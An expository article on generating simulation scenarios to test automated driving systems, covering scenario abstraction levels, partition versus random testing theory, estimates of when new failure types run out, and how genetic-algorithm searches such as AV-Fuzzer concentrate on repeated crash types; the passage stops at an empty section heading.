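# Top-down and bottom-up scenario generation in autonomous-driving testing: can functional scenarios control the diversity of safety violations?

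## Three levels of driving scenario and two directions of generating them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software that perceives the road, plans a path and controls a self-driving vehicle. Its developers have to show that it drives safely, but testing on public roads produces that evidence slowly because serious crashes are rare. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation by Wachenfeld and Winner that a developer would need 6.62 billion test kilometres for an even chance of proving that a system is twice as good as a human driver. Waymo, a leading robotaxi company, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, about a twentieth of that distance (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

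Developers therefore also test in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without hurting anyone. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also require manufacturers to validate their systems through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

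Simulated distance also has a weakness, because testers learn very little from a billion uneventful miles. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who advises a Chinese ride-hailing company on driverless taxis, told 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, that without coverage criteria, which show whether the tests include all the possible dangerous situations, nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Practitioners at an established carmaker raised the same worry when Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked them for open questions about testing. Half of their twelve questions concerned completeness, and one was how to handle an infinite space of test scenarios. Testers can't run every scenario, and how they choose among them determines what kinds of failure they are likely to see.

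### Inside a simulated test

The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the software under test drives. All other simulated vehicles are NPC ("non-player character") vehicles, a term from video games. The simulator advances the scene in small time steps and supplies the driving software with what it would perceive. The tester controls only the surroundings. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, each NPC vehicle follows a list that gives one speed and one action (keep straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane) for every second. The ego vehicle instead reacts to its surroundings. The run ends when something collides with the ego vehicle or the time runs out.

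That freedom to react makes a replay of recorded traffic a poor test. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video, because if the ego vehicle brakes, the cars around it carry on as if nothing had happened. In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, the other traffic responds too. Many research tools fall between these two: the ego vehicle reacts, but the NPC vehicles follow a script.

A test also needs criteria for judging the run. A simple criterion is whether the ego vehicle hit anything. Waymo's automated "Critic" also checks compliance with traffic law and the comfort of the braking. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, argue that such criteria belong to the test case, which consists of a scenario plus one or more criteria, and not to the scenario itself. On this view, the same scenario can fail under one criterion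 and pass under another.

### From a sentence to a set of numbers

The word "scenario" covers descriptions of very different precision. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, sorted them into three levels, and their terms have since become standard. Starting from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they noticed that different phases of development place contradictory demands on a scenario. Experts discussing hazards need plain language, while a simulator needs a machine-readable file. Engineers writing technical requirements want ranges of values, but a repeatable test needs exact ones.

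A functional scenario, in their scheme, describes the participants and their relations in words, using a vocabulary the developers have agreed on. Experts use it in the concept phase, when they define the system and assess its hazards. A logical scenario translates those words into parameters and gives each one a range, optionally with a probability distribution or conditions that link parameters. Engineers use it to write requirements they can check by measurement. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run, has one value for every parameter and serves as the basis of a test case.

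Menzel and colleagues illustrate the levels with a car that follows a truck round a motorway bend. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LeGEND*, use a livelier case: the ego vehicle travels on a straight road, and an NPC vehicle suddenly cuts in front of it from the right. That sentence is a complete functional scenario. It leaves open how fast the two vehicles travel and how much room the NPC vehicle leaves, so those quantities can serve as parameters. With ranges chosen purely for illustration, the refinement looks like this:

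| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle at the cut-in | 10 to 20 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Speed of the NPC vehicle at the cut-in | 5 to 15 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Gap between the two at the cut-in | 5 to 40 m | 12 m |

In the concrete scenario the ego vehicle closes on the NPC vehicle at 5 m/s and, if it does nothing, hits it after 2.4 seconds. Suppose the NPC vehicle holds its speed. The ego vehicle then has to lose the speed difference within the gap, which takes a steady deceleration of at least

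a = (v_ego − v_NPC)² / (2 × gap) = 5² / (2 × 12) ≈ 1.0 m/s².

That is gentle braking, and a competent system should pass. Other values in the same logical scenario give very different results. With the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, the NPC vehicle at 5 m/s and a gap of 5 metres, the formula gives 22.5 m/s², more than twice what ordinary car brakes can deliver, so no driver could avoid the crash by braking. With the ego vehicle at 10 m/s and the NPC vehicle at 15 m/s, the gap only grows and no conflict occurs. A tester can exclude such cases by requiring the ego vehicle to be the faster of the two, which is the kind of condition Menzel and colleagues allow.

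In steps of 1 m/s and 1 metre, these three short ranges give 11 × 11 × 36 = 4,356 concrete scenarios. Tang and colleagues needed more than twelve hours for 1,400 simulations, so the full grid would take about a day and a half at that pace. Every run would still be a cut-in from the right on a straight road. Finer steps would never produce the example in *SceML* (2021), a bicycle that crosses while the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection, because someone has to describe that scenario in a different sentence.

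The levels therefore nest. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats functional and logical scenarios as spaces of scenarios and a concrete scenario as one particular scenario. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, make this exact by defining a logical scenario as a function from a parameter space to concrete scenarios. For the cut-in, the parameter space is the box [10, 20] × [5, 15] × [5, 40]. They also distinguish two meanings of "concrete" scenario, the instructions for a run and the complete record of how everyone moved. The instructions fix the start and the models that drive the other vehicles, but the record also depends on the software under test, so two versions of the same driving system can be given identical parameter values and one can crash while the other has a near miss. Strictly, then,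 a tester can control the ego vehicle's speed at the cut-in only indirectly, through its starting state and the timing of the manoeuvre.

In 2021 Neurohr and a different group of colleagues added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical. An abstract scenario is formal and machine-readable, but it states constraints, whereas a logical scenario lists parameter ranges. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of the industry standard OpenSCENARIO, gives the example of a cut-in where the road must have at least two lanes and the intruding vehicle must come from the right. Software can then search any map for stretches of road that fit. A table in Hi-Drive's *Hi Drive Driving Scenario Concept V1.0* shows that ISO 34501, an international standard, also uses all four terms.

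ASAM warns that the step from a functional scenario to a formal one often depends on the user's experience or subjective interpretation. "Suddenly cuts in" might mean a gap of 5 metres to one engineer and 20 to another. Any method that starts from sentences has this ambiguity, whether a person or a language model translates them.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Menzel and colleagues conceived the levels as stages of a development process, which Tang and colleagues turned into a method for finding crashes. Their tool, LeGEND, takes functional scenarios from accident reports, uses large language models to translate them into logical scenarios, and then searches each logical scenario for dangerous concrete ones. They call this approach "top-down", which generally means choosing functional scenarios from a list first and refining them step by step until they can run.

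Bottom-up generation, by contrast, samples or searches logical or concrete scenarios without a functional level to guide the choice. The term can mislead because Neurohr and colleagues use it for widening the fixed values in recorded concrete scenarios into ranges. That method moves up the levels, whereas a bottom-up search for crashes may never do so.

The contrast between the two directions is also less sharp than their names suggest. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, distinguish scenario exploration, which varies the parameters of one given logical scenario, from scenario generation, whose results need not belong to the same logical scenario. A tester who explores the cut-in box above already has a functional scenario, which somebody wrote or at least had in mind before the search began. It stays fixed until somebody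 replaces it by hand. Both directions therefore have a functional level, but only top-down generation varies it deliberately.

Tang and colleagues argue that the logical scenario limits what this kind of exploration can find, however much the search rewards variety. This is clearly true of the cut-in box, but the argument is much weaker against a search that starts with a larger space. In the encoding that Chen and colleagues use, two NPC vehicles with three possible actions in each of ten seconds have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of manoeuvres, even before speeds are chosen. These include cut-ins from either side and a great many situations that nobody has named. The logical scenario still limits the search, but the space is so large that the practical question is which parts of it the search explores.

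Menzel and colleagues made an earlier and more modest argument for starting from categories in a 2019 paper that compared methods that generate scenarios from recorded drives with methods that use structured knowledge, such as road-building guidelines. Recordings can only yield the clusters of situations that the test vehicle happened to meet. Without a reference list of the clusters that could occur where the system is supposed to drive, nobody can tell how varied the collection is. Such official lists now exist. France's transport ministry, for example, has published functional scenarios for safety demonstrations (the current edition is DGITM (2025)). With a list, a tester can say which situations the tests have included, but not yet how many different ways of failing the tests will find.

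ASAM also describes the reverse route, in which a scenario comes before its category. A random generator triggers a bug, the engineers work out what made the situation special, and they decide that it represents a category missing from their plan. They then write the category down and produce more scenarios of the same kind. A catalogue that grows this way gets part of its variety from bottom-up search.

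### Violations, violation types and faults

"Diversity" can refer to the number of safety violations, violation types or faults, and the dispute over top-down generation is hard to follow unless these are kept separate. A safety violation is a single breach of a requirement observed in one run, such as a collision. A violation type is a group of violations that a stated rule treats as alike. Tang and colleagues group collisions by what the vehicles did beforehand, and a stricter or looser rule would give a different number of types. A fault is the defect in the driving software that causes the violations.

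Suppose the software does not react to a vehicle in the next lane until the whole vehicle has crossed the line. The ego vehicle then crashes in the cut-in scenario at a gap of 12 metres, and again at 13. These are two violations of one type, caused by one fault. The same fault may also cause a crash when a vehicle cuts in from the left, which adds a second type of violation. Two cut-in crashes may also look identical from outside but have different causes, such as the software detecting the vehicle too late in one run and braking too weakly in the other. The crash that could have been avoided only by braking at 22.5 m/s² may involve no fault.

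Developers ultimately want to find faults so they can repair them. Researchers mostly count violation types instead, because the simulator records how the vehicles moved, while tracing the cause of a crash takes an engineer's time. Tang and colleagues interpret their violation types as reflecting different aspects of system defects. That is a reasonable guess, but the cut-in example shows why more types need not mean more defects.

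Their central claim is that scenario diversity can be controlled at the functional level. This would mean that testers can choose functional scenarios to control how varied the discovered violations are, and to keep a search from using its limited simulations or computing time to find the same crash repeatedly. The strong form of the claim is that a search without functional categories cannot match that variety.

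## What sampling theory says about testing by category

The claim that testers can control diversity at the functional level is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Safety violations in different functional categories are of different types.
2. A search inside one category cannot leave it.
3. Testers decide how much of the test budget each category gets.
4. Testers can therefore choose how the violations they find spread over types.

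A search cannot leave its category by definition, as the cut-in box showed, but this applies only to the instructions for a run. The ego vehicle may still leave the road before the NPC vehicle starts to change lanes, and a bad translation may produce a box with no cut-ins. Any tester with a list of categories can decide how to divide the budget among them.

Whether violations differ between categories is an empirical question. One category may contain several types of violation, so a tester who moves on after a few crashes can miss the rest. A tester may also use budget to find the same type twice, for example if a catalogue lists cut-ins in rain and cut-ins in sunshine separately but the ego vehicle crashes in the same way in both. The argument also has an unstated empirical premise, that each category contains violations at a rate high enough for its share of the budget to find them. If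 the software handles every cut-in safely, no amount of testing will produce a cut-in crash.

Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* that tests from a single category never reveal a fault whose failing inputs all lie outside that category. Similarly, a tester who draws only on a catalogue of categories cannot find faults that occur only outside the catalogue.

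### Functional scenarios as a partition

Software testers have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as partition testing. The tester divides the set of all possible inputs into categories that do not overlap and draws some tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws the same total number of tests from the whole set. Top-down generation is partition testing with concrete scenarios as the inputs and functional scenarios as the categories. The fit is imperfect because functional scenarios can overlap (a cut-in can happen at an intersection) and a catalogue rarely covers everything. The research concerns software in general, but the mathematics does not depend on what the program does.

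Let θ be the failure rate, meaning the share of all possible inputs that make the program fail. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The chance that random testing finds at least one failure is therefore

P_random = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

In partition testing, category i has its own failure rate θ_i and gets n_i of the n tests. All the tests pass only if they pass in every category, so

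P_partition = 1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

where Π means multiplying over all the categories. Both formulas assume that the tester draws tests independently, gives every input in the set or category the same chance, and may draw the same input twice.

For example, suppose the space has two equal halves, with a failure rate of 2% in one and zero in the other, and the tester can run 100 tests. Random testing across the whole space finds a failure with probability 63.4%. Running 50 tests in each half raises this only to 63.6%. Running all 100 in the faulty half raises it to 86.7%, while running all 100 in the other half reduces it to zero. Dividing the space therefore made almost no difference by itself, and the result depended mainly on how the tester allocated the tests. A tester who doesn't know which half is faulty could as easily lower the probability of finding a failure as raise it by favoring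 one half.

### When categories raise the chance of finding a failure

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated partition testing and random testing and found them almost equally good. This surprised many people, because partition testing uses knowledge about the program and random testing uses hardly any. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that the result came from the particular settings, so they tried others. In their base case there were 25 categories with one test in each. Each category had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of its inputs. Partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66, but 32 random tests did as well as the 25 partition tests. When they varied the number of categories, the number of tests and the failure rates, random testing was always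 at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone categories small, so that random tests seldom reached them. In one experiment with 24 such hidden categories, partition testing was clearly better when each had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input and failures were rare overall. When they cut that chance to 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because the tests in the hidden categories were mostly wasted. They had also expected partition testing to need homogeneous categories, in which either every input fails or none does, but this mattered much less than they thought. The largest loss from mixed categories was 22%. They concluded that the advantage of partition testing comes only from sampling more heavily where failures can occur.

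A catalogue of scenarios that aims to cover everything traffic might do does not show where the software is weak. Accident reports, which Tang and colleagues use, at least describe situations that were dangerous for somebody, though not necessarily for the software under test. Hamlet and Taylor recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before or were redesigned late. For a driving system, that would mean more tests of manoeuvres that engineers have recently reworked.

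In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. By then, other researchers had also replaced simulations with theorems. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) bring these theorems together in *Proportional sampling strategy*.

Weyuker and Jeng gave the first formal analysis in 1991. They showed that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. It does well when some category has a high concentration of failing inputs, and badly when the failing inputs lie in categories that get few tests. They also showed that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all the categories have the same size and get the same number of tests. A tester can check this condition without knowing where the failures are. In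 that case, the two methods are equally likely to find a failure when the failing inputs are evenly divided among the categories.

Functional scenarios are hardly ever the same size, so this condition is of little use for driving. In 1994 Chen and Yu removed the restriction with what they called proportional sampling: a category that holds 10% of the space gets 10% of the tests. Partition testing is then never worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie. The reason is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. If category i holds a share p_i of the space and gets n × p_i tests, then

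Π (1 − θ_i)^(p_i) ≤ Σ p_i (1 − θ_i) = 1 − θ,

and raising both sides to the power n gives the result. Chen and Yu later proved the converse as well. Proportional sampling is the only allocation that is safe for every program, so a tester who departs from it will do worse than random testing on some program.

The guarantee is popular because it holds for any way of drawing the categories. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) extended it to metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs a program several times and checks whether the results are related as they should be. But the guarantee does not imply a large improvement over random testing. The 2001 survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment in which a version of proportional sampling, with equal-sized categories and one test in each, beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

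It is also hard to apply to driving in practice, because the size of a category is the share of scenarios that a random generator would put there, and this depends on the generator. A tester can estimate the share of cut-ins by generating several thousand random scenarios and counting them, but another generator would give a different figure. When the proportions don't yield whole numbers of tests, the survey recommends giving every category one test and then repeatedly adding a test to the category with the lowest sampling rate. With ten tests and categories that hold 80, 10, 5, 4 and 1% of the space, the largest category gets six tests and the others get one each.

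Gutjahr's 1999 result is much more favourable to categories. He treated the failure rates as unknown and compared the methods on average over the tester's uncertainty, whereas Chen and Yu had compared them in the worst case. If the failure rates are independent and the tester expects the same rate in every category, partition testing with k categories can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

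An example with the same five categories shows where the factor comes from. Suppose each category has a 1% chance that all its inputs fail, and otherwise none do. One test in each category then finds a failure with probability 4.9%. Five random tests mostly land in the largest category and reach only 1.9 different categories on average. Because tests in the same category all give the same result, the random tests have only about a 1.9% chance of finding a failure. The ratio between the two probabilities would approach five if the largest category held nearly the whole space.

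Both conditions are doubtful for driving software. Independence fails if one fault, such as late detection of vehicles in the next lane, causes crashes in several categories, and expectations are unequal if engineers already know that unprotected left turns are harder than following a car. Still, a tester who knows little about the software and has categories of very unequal size is roughly in the situation Gutjahr assumes. For that tester, one test in a rare category is more useful than the eightieth test in a common one.

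### From one failure to many types

All of these results concern the chance of finding at least one failure, so one crash counts the same as fifty different ones. Maximizing that chance can conflict with finding a variety of failures. Chan and colleagues show that if a tester knows which categories fail more often, shifting tests towards them never lowers the chance of finding a failure, and the best allocation puts every test in the category with the highest failure rate. They note that nobody tests this way, because the purpose of testing is to reveal all the faults.

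Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, proposed a measure closer to variety, the expected number of distinct failures. In one of their examples, a program has two categories. The first contains two inputs, one of which fails, and the second contains ten, four of which fail. A tester who runs all twelve tests in the first category can expect six failures, all of them the same. A tester who runs two tests in the first category and ten in the second can expect only five failures, of which about 3.4 are distinct. Counting failures favours the tester who keeps finding the same one, which is the problem that top-down generation is supposed to solve.

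If a category has d_i inputs and m_i of them fail, the expected number of distinct failures after n_i tests is m_i × [1 − (1 − 1/d_i)^(n_i)], and the total is the sum over all categories. Leung and colleagues proved that proportional sampling always beats random testing on this measure if tests can repeat. If the tester never repeats an input, every failure is distinct, so the measure is the number of failing tests. Leung and colleagues also showed that, without repeats, proportional sampling is no longer guaranteed to match random testing's chance of finding at least one failure, although in their example with 1,000 inputs the difference is tiny (0.3944 against 0.3946).

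The measure doesn't go far enough for driving, where parameters vary almost continuously and a search hardly ever runs exactly the same scenario twice. Cut-in crashes at gaps of 12 and 13 metres would count as two distinct failures, not as one violation type. The formula has to count types instead. Let q_j be the share of all concrete scenarios that produce type j. Random testing can then expect to find

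Σ [1 − (1 − q_j)^n]

types, summing over all of them. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, use this formula for distinct errors and credit it to Duran and Ntafos. For partition testing, each term becomes 1 − Π (1 − θ_ij)^(n_i), where θ_ij is the chance that a test in category i produces type j. The theorem about proportional sampling holds for each type separately, so it also holds for the sum: with independent draws, proportional sampling never finds fewer types than random testing on average.

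Now take 100 tests and the five categories with 80, 10, 5, 4 and 1% of the space. Suppose first that each category has one violation type of its own, which occurs in 5% of its scenarios. Then suppose instead that all five types lie in the largest category, each in 1% of its scenarios, and that the other categories are free of violations. The expected numbers of types are:

| Allocation of the 100 tests | One type in each category | All five types in the largest category |
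|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Proportional (80, 10, 5, 4, 1) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Equal quotas (20 each) | 3.2 | 0.9 |

With one type in each category, equal quotas find about 75% more types than random testing. Because the failure rate is 5% in every category, every allocation has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one violation and is expected to find five. On average, four of those five come from the largest category under random testing, while one comes from each category under equal quotas. This is the effect to expect from Tang and colleagues' argument, since the tester controls how the violations are spread across categories without reducing their expected number.

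When all five types are in the largest category, equal quotas find only a third as many types as random testing, because 80 of the 100 tests go to categories where no violation can occur. A finer catalogue doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a tester splits the large category into five parts, each containing exactly one type. Equal quotas then give each of the nine categories about 11 tests, and the expected number of types found rises from 0.9 to 2.2. That is still below random testing, because 44% of the tests go to the four empty categories.

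The gain therefore depends on whether the categories match the places where failures differ. The catalogue is the same in both versions of the example and describes traffic equally well in both, so a tester cannot use it to work out which version the software resembles. Proportional sampling avoids the bad outcome but gives up nearly all of the benefit (it finds 1.85 types of failure, and random testing finds 1.83). To get more variety than random testing provides, a tester has to over-sample the small categories and accept the risk that they contain no failures.

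### How much a systematic test may cost

The comparison so far gives both methods the same number of tests, but a systematic test usually takes longer because somebody has to write the catalogue and translate each entry into parameters. A random generator could run extra simulations in that time. In the favourable version of the example, random testing needs about 390 tests to reach the 3.2 types that equal quotas find with 100. Quotas are therefore worthwhile as long as each test, including preparation, takes less than 3.9 times as long as a random one.

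Böhme and Paul worked out such limits in general. They imagined an ideal systematic method that is given the regions of the input space in which all inputs behave alike, either all revealing the same error or all revealing none. It tests each region exactly once, in random order, and each test takes c times as long as a random test. The ideal method makes steady progress, whereas random testing starts fast and slows down as more of its tests land in regions it has already tested. They asked how large c can be before random testing reaches the same result sooner.

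The answer depends on the goal. If the tester wants to have sampled regions that make up a share x of the input space, random testing is more efficient on average once c exceeds roughly

1 / (e × x × (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. For 90% of the space the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For 99% the limit is 37. These are generous ceilings. In Böhme and Paul's simulations with 1,000 regions, the true break-even cost for 99% never exceeded 7.

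Covering most of the space is a poor proxy for variety, because rare kinds of failure take up little of it. For a tester who wants as many different errors as possible in a fixed time, they give another ceiling:

c ≤ (n / k) / (1 − (1 − q_min)^n).

Here n is the number of random tests that fit into the available time, k is the number of regions, and q_min is the share of the space taken up by the smallest region that contains an error. The smaller that region is, the longer a systematic test can take before random testing becomes more efficient. In one simulation, most regions were very small, and random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The ideal method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors.

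Driving simulation is a fairly favourable case for systematic methods because the runs are slow. At Tang and colleagues' pace, a run takes about half a minute. If translating one functional scenario took five minutes and the tester then ran it with 20 sets of values, the translation would add 15 seconds to each run, and c would be about 1.5. For a program that runs in milliseconds, the same five minutes would make c far too high. The limits also assume an ideal method that never tests a region twice and never misses one. A real catalogue repeats some regions and misses others, so a real top-down method has to take less time per test than the formulas suggest.

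Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random testing, which finds common errors faster, and switching to systematic testing, which finds rare ones faster, when the expected wait for the next discovery exceeds the time one systematic test takes. If all regions are the same size and c is 2, the tester should switch after discovering half the regions. For driving, this would mean generating scenarios bottom-up until new types become scarce and only then turning to the catalogue.

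### When new types run out

To follow that advice, a tester has to know when new types are becoming scarce. In the worked example, random testing finds 1.8 types in the first 100 tests, 1.4 more in the next 300 and only 0.9 more in the 600 after that. The type in the smallest category occurs in one scenario out of 2,000, so 1,000 random tests have only a 39% chance of finding it. With equal quotas, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal all five types. But a real tester doesn't know that there are five, and a long run of tests without a new type may mean either that the list is complete or that the remaining types are rare.

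Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a rainforest from a limited number of specimens. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to testing. Each test corresponds to a captured animal, and each kind of result the tester wants to find corresponds to a species. The main idea is that the rare species in a sample provide most of the information about the species not yet found. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

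Two estimates follow from this. Let f₁ be the number of species seen exactly once in n tests and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new species is f₁/n. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of species adds

((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

to the number already seen. Suppose 1,000 simulations have produced eight types of collision, three of them once and two of them twice. The chance that the next run reveals a new type is then about 0.3%, or one new type in roughly 330 runs, and the estimated total is 8 + 2.25, or about ten. A tester could decide on that basis whether two more types are worth several hundred simulations each.

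Böhme tried this on a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and counted the different paths the inputs took through an image-processing library. After twelve hours the fuzzer had found about 5,000 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. From these counts, the formula gave an estimate of 78% for the share of reachable paths already found. The estimate was 98% after a day, and six more days of testing added only two percentage points.

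Böhme notes that the estimates apply only to what the generator can produce. If a tester samples cut-ins until the estimated chance of a new type is close to zero, the result applies to cut-ins, not to bicycles at intersections. This is useful for top-down generation because the tester can apply the estimates to each category separately and move the remaining budget from exhausted categories to productive ones. However, the tester cannot use the estimates to detect that a category is missing from the catalogue.

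Rare types also make the estimates sensitive to how the tester defines a type. If the definition is very fine, nearly every crash is its own type, so f₁ almost equals the number of crashes and the formula predicts that new types will keep appearing indefinitely. New types seem to run out early if the definition is coarse.

### Searches that learn from earlier tests

Most tools that look for driving failures don't sample independently. They score each simulation with a fitness function, keep the most dangerous scenarios and vary them, so later tests depend on earlier ones, which none of the theorems above covers. The formula 1 − (1 − θ)^n is likely to underestimate a good search's chance of finding a crash, because the search can quickly reach one that random tests would hit once in a thousand attempts. It can also overestimate the variety of crashes found afterwards, because scenarios similar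 to one that crashed tend to produce the same type of crash.

In the example, a search whose fitness scores are highest in the largest category might spend 96 tests there and one in each of the others. If the tests within each category still behaved like random ones, the search would find 1.2 types on average, fewer than the 1.8 found by purely random testing. A quota of 20 tests per category would prevent this concentration, whatever the fitness function rewards.

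Learning from earlier tests can also increase variety. Suppose a tester works through the five categories in turn and leaves each one as soon as it produces a violation. With one violation type per category, 100 tests reveal 4.1 types on average, compared with 3.2 for fixed quotas, because no test goes to a category whose only type is already known. This tester needs functional categories to know when to move on, but other methods, such as adaptive random testing, spread their tests without them. In adaptive random testing, the tester generates several candidates and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, this took far fewer tests than random testing, up to 50% fewer, to find the first failure in 9 of 12 programs. It helped when failing inputs lay close together and made little difference in the three programs where they were scattered.

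The species estimates hold up somewhat better than the theorems. Böhme's fuzzer was adaptive, and in tests on six programs he found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as testing went on. They could still be badly wrong in the short run. Ten minutes into the session on the image library, the estimate was that the tests would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements after another five minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. The fuzzer had evidently reached a new part of the program, and there was no sign of this in the earlier sample. A driving search that found a new way to make the ego vehicle crash would make a forecast wrong in the same way.

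Two parts of the argument for top-down generation hold even when the search is adaptive, because they never depended on independent sampling. The search cannot leave a category whose boundaries the tester has fixed, and the tester decides how many simulations to run there. How many types of violation those simulations find depends on how the search behaves inside the category. The comparison with bottom-up generation depends just as much on whether a search without categories keeps returning to the same crash.

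## How searches without functional categories work, and why they repeat themselves

Most bottom-up searches for crashes use a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. It generates each new population of scenarios mainly from the highest scorers in the last one, so a search can easily simulate hundreds of variations of a single crash.

### One generation of a search

The algorithm needs scenarios in a form that it can cut up and recombine. In the encoding that Chen and colleagues use, six seconds of one NPC vehicle's movement might look like this:

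| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Action | straight | straight | left | straight | straight | straight |

The vehicle changes to the left lane in the third second and then slows down. If the ego vehicle is just behind in that lane, this is a cut-in from the right, but the encoding does not label it as one. A scenario with two NPC vehicles has two such sets of entries.

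The first generation is random. The simulator runs each scenario, and the fitness function scores it. The algorithm then selects parents, favoring those with high scores, and makes new scenarios from them by crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps parts between two parents, such as one NPC vehicle with all its entries. Mutation changes an entry at random, so the vehicle above might slow to 4 m/s in the fifth second or never change lanes. The cycle repeats with the new scenarios until the test budget runs out.

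### AV-Fuzzer

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) built *AV-FUZZER*, a search of this kind that many later researchers use as a baseline. They tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on a freeway and an urban road. The NPC vehicles could keep their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s.

Their fitness function uses a quantity called safety potential,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

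where d_safe is the farthest a vehicle can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. Suppose a stationary car is 40 metres ahead and comfortable braking means 3 m/s². At 15 m/s the ego vehicle needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, so δ is 2.5 metres. At 16 m/s it needs 42.7 metres, and δ falls to −2.7. AV-Fuzzer measures δ four times a second and scores the scenario by the lowest value, with a lower δ earning a better score. A scenario in which nothing dangerous happened scores badly, even if one more change would have made it deadly.

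AV-Fuzzer selects parents by "roulette", so a scenario with twice the score is twice as likely to be chosen. When a scenario looks especially dangerous, the tool pauses the main search and starts a local one. The local population consists entirely of copies of that scenario, which the tool mutates at twice the usual rate. If this produces a more dangerous variant, it replaces the original in the main population. Tang and colleagues credit this local search for the large number of crashes that AV-Fuzzer finds.

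Li and colleagues expected the search to get stuck, so they added a random restart. When the score stops improving on the average of the last five generations, AV-Fuzzer generates 1,000 random candidates, works out the paths their NPC vehicles would take, and restarts from the candidates that differ most from everything it has tried. This selection is close to adaptive random testing and needs no simulation, because it compares only planned paths. But the comparison doesn't show whether the ego vehicle will react differently, so two very different traffic patterns may lead to the same crash.

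In the first 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, which Li and colleagues sorted into five types. Another 180 hours, or about 3,000 simulations, produced 46 more crashes but no new types. A random generator found only one type in 200 hours, and a search based on reinforcement learning found two. The fitness function therefore increased variety in this experiment, because a search that rarely finds crashes cannot find many types of them.

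Li and colleagues interpret the lack of new types as saturation. This could mean that Apollo can crash in only five ways on these two roads, or that more ways exist but AV-Fuzzer could find only five. The Good-Turing estimate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it applies only to scenarios that this search tends to produce. The comparison by Chen and colleagues favours the second explanation, since other searches on the same straight road kept finding new types after AV-Fuzzer had levelled off.

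### How the population narrows

Chen and colleagues also plotted 100 consecutive steps of an AV-Fuzzer run and coloured each collision by type. The collisions came in groups that had evolved from common parents, and every collision in a group was of the same type. In their explanation, the algorithm keeps choosing a small set of similar scenarios as parents because these are already close to a collision, and it leaves out other hazardous scenarios in which the vehicles have not yet come very near each other.

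This can happen within a few generations. Suppose a quarter of the population consists of near misses from one kind of cut-in, and each scores three times as high as any other scenario. With roulette selection, the cut-ins would make up, on average, half of the next generation, three quarters of the one after that and nine tenths of the third, if their offspring score as well as they do. By then, crossover mostly combines cut-ins with other cut-ins. Mutation can still introduce a different manoeuvre, but the new scenario usually starts out far from a crash, so it gets a low score and will probably disappear before further mutations can make it dangerous.

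The trace covers only a short stretch of one run and comes from a paper presenting a rival method. It doesn't show how soon a restart breaks the pattern, and AV-Fuzzer does find several types over a complete run. Still, one would expect this pattern from the algorithm's design, particularly because its local search starts with copies of one scenario. Some repetition is also useful. If Apollo crashes in twenty variants of a cut-in, engineers can see the range of speeds and gaps over which the problem occurs, though they learn very little more by the hundredth variant.

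### Two causes of repetition

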